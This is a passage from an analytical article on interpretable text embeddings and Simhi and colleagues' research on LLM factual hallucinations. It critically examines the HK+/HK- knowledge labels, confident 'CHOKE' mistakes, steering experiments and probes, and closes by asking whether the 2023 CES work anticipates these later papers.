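Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, get around this by reading all the texts with one large language model, using about 61,500 labelled features. They found differences between the answers of different chatbots at a half to an eighth of the cost of asking a language model to look for them. They also had to relabel the 200 most important features to guard against bad labels. Their method describes the texts as the reading model represents them, so it couldn't have found that SBERT puts FC Barcelona near Spanish politics.

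Other recent methods also use a predefined list. Wang and colleagues' method is the closest to CES. Each of its dimensions is the cosine similarity to one of up to 500 sample texts, chosen to be far apart. It performs well, but they accept that a similarity score is harder to interpret than the answer to a question. Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, use yes/no questions instead, partly because people may disagree about how to interpret a long list of similarity scores. Their questions form a hierarchy, and the level they recommend has 3,462 questions, almost exactly the size of CES's third level. A question such as "Is it about marketing?" should get a "no" for the story about a virus. But the answers come from a network trained to imitate a language model's answers, so they would tend to hide the embedding model's own mistakes.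 Oda and colleagues measured readability by counting how many questions a person would have to check, and acknowledge that they still need a fuller evaluation with people.

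## Simhi's later experiments on wrong answers despite knowledge

After her master's degree, Simhi began a PhD at the Technion with Yonatan Belinkov on hallucinations, safety and interpretability. Her work there includes ManagerBench, a benchmark for AI agents, and four papers on hallucinations from 2024 and 2025. In those papers, "hallucination" mostly means a factually wrong answer to a short question, and the focus is mainly on questions the same model can also answer correctly.

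### Sorting questions by what a model knows

A model may answer wrongly because it lacks the right answer or because it fails to produce an answer it has. It needs outside information in the first case, while a different prompt or a change to its internal computation might be enough in the second. To separate the two cases, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs*, drew five answers to each question from Llama-2-7B, with some randomness in the choice of words. They counted the answer as known if at least four of the five were right, and dropped all other questions.

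To provoke mistakes, they put three false question-and-answer pairs before each known question, such as a pair that gives helium as the element with the symbol H. When the next question was which colour lies between red and yellow, the model answered green. However, the prompts in the paper's examples also introduce each answer with the words "wrong answer". A wrong answer is then a sensible continuation of the text, so it hardly counts as a hallucination.

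A second experiment used passages that contradict the model's knowledge. One gives the number of chromosomes in a human cell as 2. The model was supposed to rely on the passage, so the true answer, 46, counted as a hallucination.

The researchers then tried steering, which means adding a vector to the model's hidden states while it runs. To get the vector, they subtracted the average hidden state for hallucinations from the average for good answers and scaled the difference. For example, if good answers average (3, 1) and hallucinations average (1, 2), the difference is (2, −1). Adding half of it moves a hidden state from (1, 3) to (2, 2.5).

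On the trivia questions with false examples, the unsteered model answered 49% correctly, because the researchers had made half the test set out of questions it got wrong. Steering the attention blocks, the parts of a model that move information between words, raised this to 57%. Steering the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, raised it to 62% when the researchers intervened only where a probe (a simple classifier trained on hidden states) predicted a hallucination, but lowered it to 14% when they intervened on every question.

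The results on the altered passages show that a single score can mislead. When the researchers steered the residual stream every time, the model ranked the passage's answer above its own remembered answer in 81% of cases, up from 50%. By that measure, this was the best method. But the model wrote the passage's answer in only 0.5% of cases, down from 8%. Its output had collapsed into strings such as "Hol Hol Hol".

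### Ignorance and error

In October 2024, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues named the two kinds of mistake in a second paper, *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*. They call a wrong answer HK- if the model doesn't know the right answer and HK+ if it does. They took six answers per question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Mistral, Llama and Gemma). They counted a model as knowing the answer if all six were right and as not knowing it if none were. They set aside the remaining questions, about 5% of the total.

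They then asked the known questions again after four kinds of opening text. "Truthful" prompts ask for accurate answers. "Persona" prompts ask for help in the voice of a character, such as a nervous grandmother. The "Alice-Bob" prompt contains typos and describes a weak student who only needs to pass a test. "Snowballing" prompts contain false answers to other questions. Finally, they tried to correct the mistakes by adding an instruction to be factual and precise "regardless of any issues in the text". The ranges below cover the three models and two sets of questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

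| Opening text | Wrong answers to known questions | HK+ mistakes corrected | HK- mistakes corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 4–12% | 17–34% | 1.6–2.4% |
| Persona | 4–13% | 21–35% | 1.6–3.2% |
| Alice-Bob | 4–14% | 17–28% | 0.8–2.4% |
| Snowballing | 11–24% | 9–51% | 1.2–2.8% |

The Truthful row is the most surprising. Llama correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox after being told to be truthful. The mistakes in this row can't come from false examples or a hint that wrong answers are acceptable.

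The same row also makes the correction look less impressive. The Truthful prompts are paraphrases of "Generate answers that are entirely factual and precise", and the corrective instruction is that sentence with a few words added. So the model made the mistake after one request for accuracy, and a second, nearly identical request corrected up to a third of the cases. The meaning of the request can hardly explain both the mistake and the correction. More likely, the model's answers to these questions change easily, and almost any new wording would make some of them correct again. Adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length would test this.

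Whether a model counts as knowing an answer also depends on the prompt. The knowledge test showed the model three solved questions before the real one, while the Truthful, Persona and Alice-Bob prompts included only one. In a check on 1,000 questions, knowledge labels from a prompt with no solved questions matched the other labels only about 80% of the time. Some HK+ mistakes may therefore occur because the model had fewer examples to follow.

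The three models made mostly different mistakes. Simhi and colleagues took the questions that two models both knew and divided the number of HK+ mistakes they shared by the number that either made. This ratio, the Jaccard similarity, ranged from 0.1 to 0.36. It would be about 0.03 if the two models each failed independently on 5% of the questions, and 0.11 if they each failed on 20%. The higher values are well above chance, which suggests that several models are prone to make mistakes on some of the same questions. But even at 0.36, one model's HK+ mistakes would be a poor predictor of another's.

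Simhi and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish correct answers, HK+ mistakes and HK- mistakes. The probes were 60% to 70% accurate with the Snowballing prompts but only about 50% accurate with the milder ones, compared with 33% for guessing. The six-answer test requires the right answer in advance, which a real user's question doesn't supply. A system that looked up facts for HK- mistakes and re-prompted for HK+ mistakes would therefore have to rely on something like these probes, and 50% accuracy would often lead to the wrong remedy.

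### Confident mistakes

Many methods for catching hallucinations assume that a model is less certain when it is wrong. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for exceptions, which they call CHOKE, for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence". A mistake counts as CHOKE if the model passes the knowledge test but answers wrongly with high certainty when the prompt is slightly different.

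They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and how much the meaning of repeated answers varied. For each measure they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the HK+ mistakes counted as certain. For the base version of Mistral, one of the cut-offs was a probability of 0.5, and about 20% of mistakes exceeded it. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, about 20% of Mistral's mistakes had a probability of 0.9 or more.

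The researchers removed apparent mistakes that might be correct answers in other words, such as synonyms and near-identical spellings. This eliminated 10% to 45% of the candidates. They describe the filter as very harsh, so many of the removed answers may have been wrong after all. Still, the size of the cut suggests that the October 2024 error rates, which are based on exact matching, are somewhat too high.

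A model can be well calibrated and still make confident mistakes. If it gives answers a probability of 0.9, for example, good calibration means that about one in ten of them is wrong. Suppose a model knows the answers to 10,000 questions but gets 500 wrong after the prompt is changed, and gives 100 of those wrong answers a probability of at least 0.9. If half of its 9,500 right answers are also that confident, only 100 of its 4,850 confident answers are wrong, or about 2%. A user would therefore be right to trust the model's certainty in general, despite those 100 mistakes.

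Simhi and colleagues also tested whether the confident mistakes were noise by comparing two prompts, the Alice-Bob text and a child asking for help with a school project. With confidence measured by first-token probability, the Jaccard similarity between the confident mistakes under the two prompts was 0.18 to 0.36, compared with 0.03 to 0.13 for randomly chosen mistakes. This is good evidence that confident mistakes are repeatable, but weaker evidence that they are a distinct kind of failure, because some questions may get confident answers, right or wrong, under any prompt.

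Methods that withhold uncertain answers did badly on CHOKE mistakes, which is almost inevitable because the definition requires the model to be highly certain. A probe doesn't depend on the model's certainty in the same way. The published version, from November 2025, adds a probe-based method, which Simhi and colleagues found did better on these mistakes than existing methods.

### Steering as a check on the labels

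In *HACK* (October 2025), Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues combined the two lines of work. They classified hallucinations by knowledge and certainty, and renamed the confident HK+ cases "certainty misalignment". They also replaced the Snowballing prompts with more ordinary ones, including "Please help me with the next questions!" Across all the prompts, 3% to 14% of answers to known questions were wrong. With the ordinary prompts, 9% to 43% of those mistakes were confident. A probe trained with extra examples of such mistakes beat general-purpose methods by 1% to 5%.

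The paper also tries to solve a problem with the earlier ones: nobody can look inside a model and see whether it knows a fact. Steering supplies no new facts, so if the labels are right, it should correct HK+ mistakes and fail on HK- mistakes. In their summary, the researchers report that it corrected up to 22% of HK+ mistakes and under 8% of HK- mistakes. On TriviaQA, the ranges were 13% to 21% and 5% to 7%, respectively.

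The difference is real, but it is a weak check on the labels. The researchers selected HK+ questions because the model had answered them correctly six times out of six under another prompt, and HK- questions because it had failed all six times. The model should therefore recover the right answer to HK+ questions more often after almost any disturbance, since that was its usual answer. Steering may have restored knowledge or only weakened the effect of the new prompt.

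A better test would add a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. If the random vector corrected 3% of HK+ mistakes while the steering vector corrected 20%, the direction would clearly matter. If the random vector corrected 15%, most of the recovery would come from how the researchers chose the questions. Counting how many right answers each vector made wrong would also help.

The HK- results are harder to reconcile with the reasoning behind the check. If steering can succeed only when the model knows the answer, then every corrected HK- mistake was mislabelled. With one set of prompts, steering corrected 21% of Gemma's HK+ mistakes and 5% of its HK- mistakes. If steering works equally well whenever the model knows the answer, Gemma knew the answer to roughly 22% of the questions labelled HK-. For Llama with the Alice-Bob prompt, the same calculation gives 56%.

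These estimates are probably too high, because a steered model can also guess correctly. For example, a question about which ocean contains a trench has only a few plausible answers. But if lucky guesses can explain the HK- results, they can also explain part of the HK+ results. Simhi and colleagues conclude that researchers need better ways to detect knowledge, and they cite evidence that models can encode facts they consistently fail to state.

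The labels are still useful for describing behaviour. The model avoids HK+ mistakes under a standard prompt but keeps making HK- mistakes. That difference is enough to justify different remedies, but it doesn't show that the fact is present in the model only in the HK+ case.

### Larger and newer models

Most of these experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The exception was Gemma-2-27B, whose confidence in its mistakes was similar to that of the 9-billion-parameter version or slightly higher.

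A 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, covers Qwen and Llama models from 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. To test whether a model knew the right answer without using a second prompt, the researchers added up the probabilities of different wordings of that answer as the model began to reply. In 16% to 47% of the hallucinations by instruction-tuned models, the right answer already had substantial probability, and this share rose steadily with model size.

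For example, suppose a model gives "US", "America" and "United States" a probability of 0.2 each, and "Canada" 0.3. The right answer, the United States, has twice the total probability of Canada, but a model that picks the single most likely wording outputs "Canada". The researchers found this pattern when they compared mistakes with correct answers that had similar total probability. The probability was spread over several wordings in the mistakes and concentrated on one in the correct answers.

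This is better evidence for mistakes despite knowledge than the steering check, because it measures support for the right answer under the same prompt that produced the mistake. It also suggests that making models larger won't by itself remove the problem. However, the figures are shares of all mistakes, so if a larger model makes far fewer mistakes overall, it could make fewer of this kind even as their share rises.

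One can conclude little about CHOKE in particular from this result. If a wrong answer's first token has a probability of 0.9, at most 0.1 is left for answers that begin differently. The most confident CHOKE cases therefore leave almost no probability for the right answer, and probably need another explanation.

### Whether the 2023 paper anticipates this work

None of the four papers cites CES. The first version of the February 2025 paper cites one earlier work by Simhi, the October 2024 paper on HK- and HK+. The steering method follows 2023 work by Kenneth Li and colleagues, and the knowledge test follows 2024 work by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues. Reading CES as the first step towards these experiments is therefore an interpretation.

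Simhi's later papers are similar to the CES work in several ways. CES was meant to describe what a model represents, including its mistakes, and the later papers separate what a model can answer from what it does answer. In both periods, Simhi examined hidden states layer by layer and compared models on the same input, using "FC Barcelona" in 2023 and shared trivia questions in 2024. An objection similar to the random-words objection to the classifier test also applies to the steering experiment, where the ranking score rose while the model wrote nonsense.

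But most of this is common practice in interpretability research. Probing models layer by layer was already routine, and a new member of Belinkov's group who hadn't worked on CES might well have run the same experiments. The shared suspicion of easy scores is more distinctive, though it is a habit of good research rather than a method taken from an earlier paper.

The methods are very different. CES names its dimensions and does not change the model, while the later experiments need access to hidden states, find directions labeled only "correct" and "hallucinated", and change the model's computation to see what happens.

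CES would also be a poor tool for finding these mistakes, because its dimensions are topics, and none of them measures whether an answer is wrong. Polar bears and Arctic foxes are both Arctic mammals, so the two answers should score high on many of the same categories. Adding a category called "Errors" wouldn't help, because it would pick out texts about errors, while a false statement about Greenland's national animal is about Greenland and animals.

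The concept scores could still contain the information in a form that people can't interpret. A long enough list of scores can preserve everything in a normalised vector, so a classifier trained on them could in principle detect hallucinations about as well as a probe. But its weights might be spread over thousands of categories, whose names would then explain very little.

CES might be more useful as a control for the probes. Questions that a model can't answer are probably more often about obscure subjects, so a probe that separates HK- from HK+ may partly be detecting the subject. CES could convert each question into scores for a few dozen broad categories, and a classifier could be trained on those scores alone. If the classifier came close to the 50% that the probes reached with the milder prompts, the probes would have learned little about knowledge beyond what can be predicted from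 the topic.
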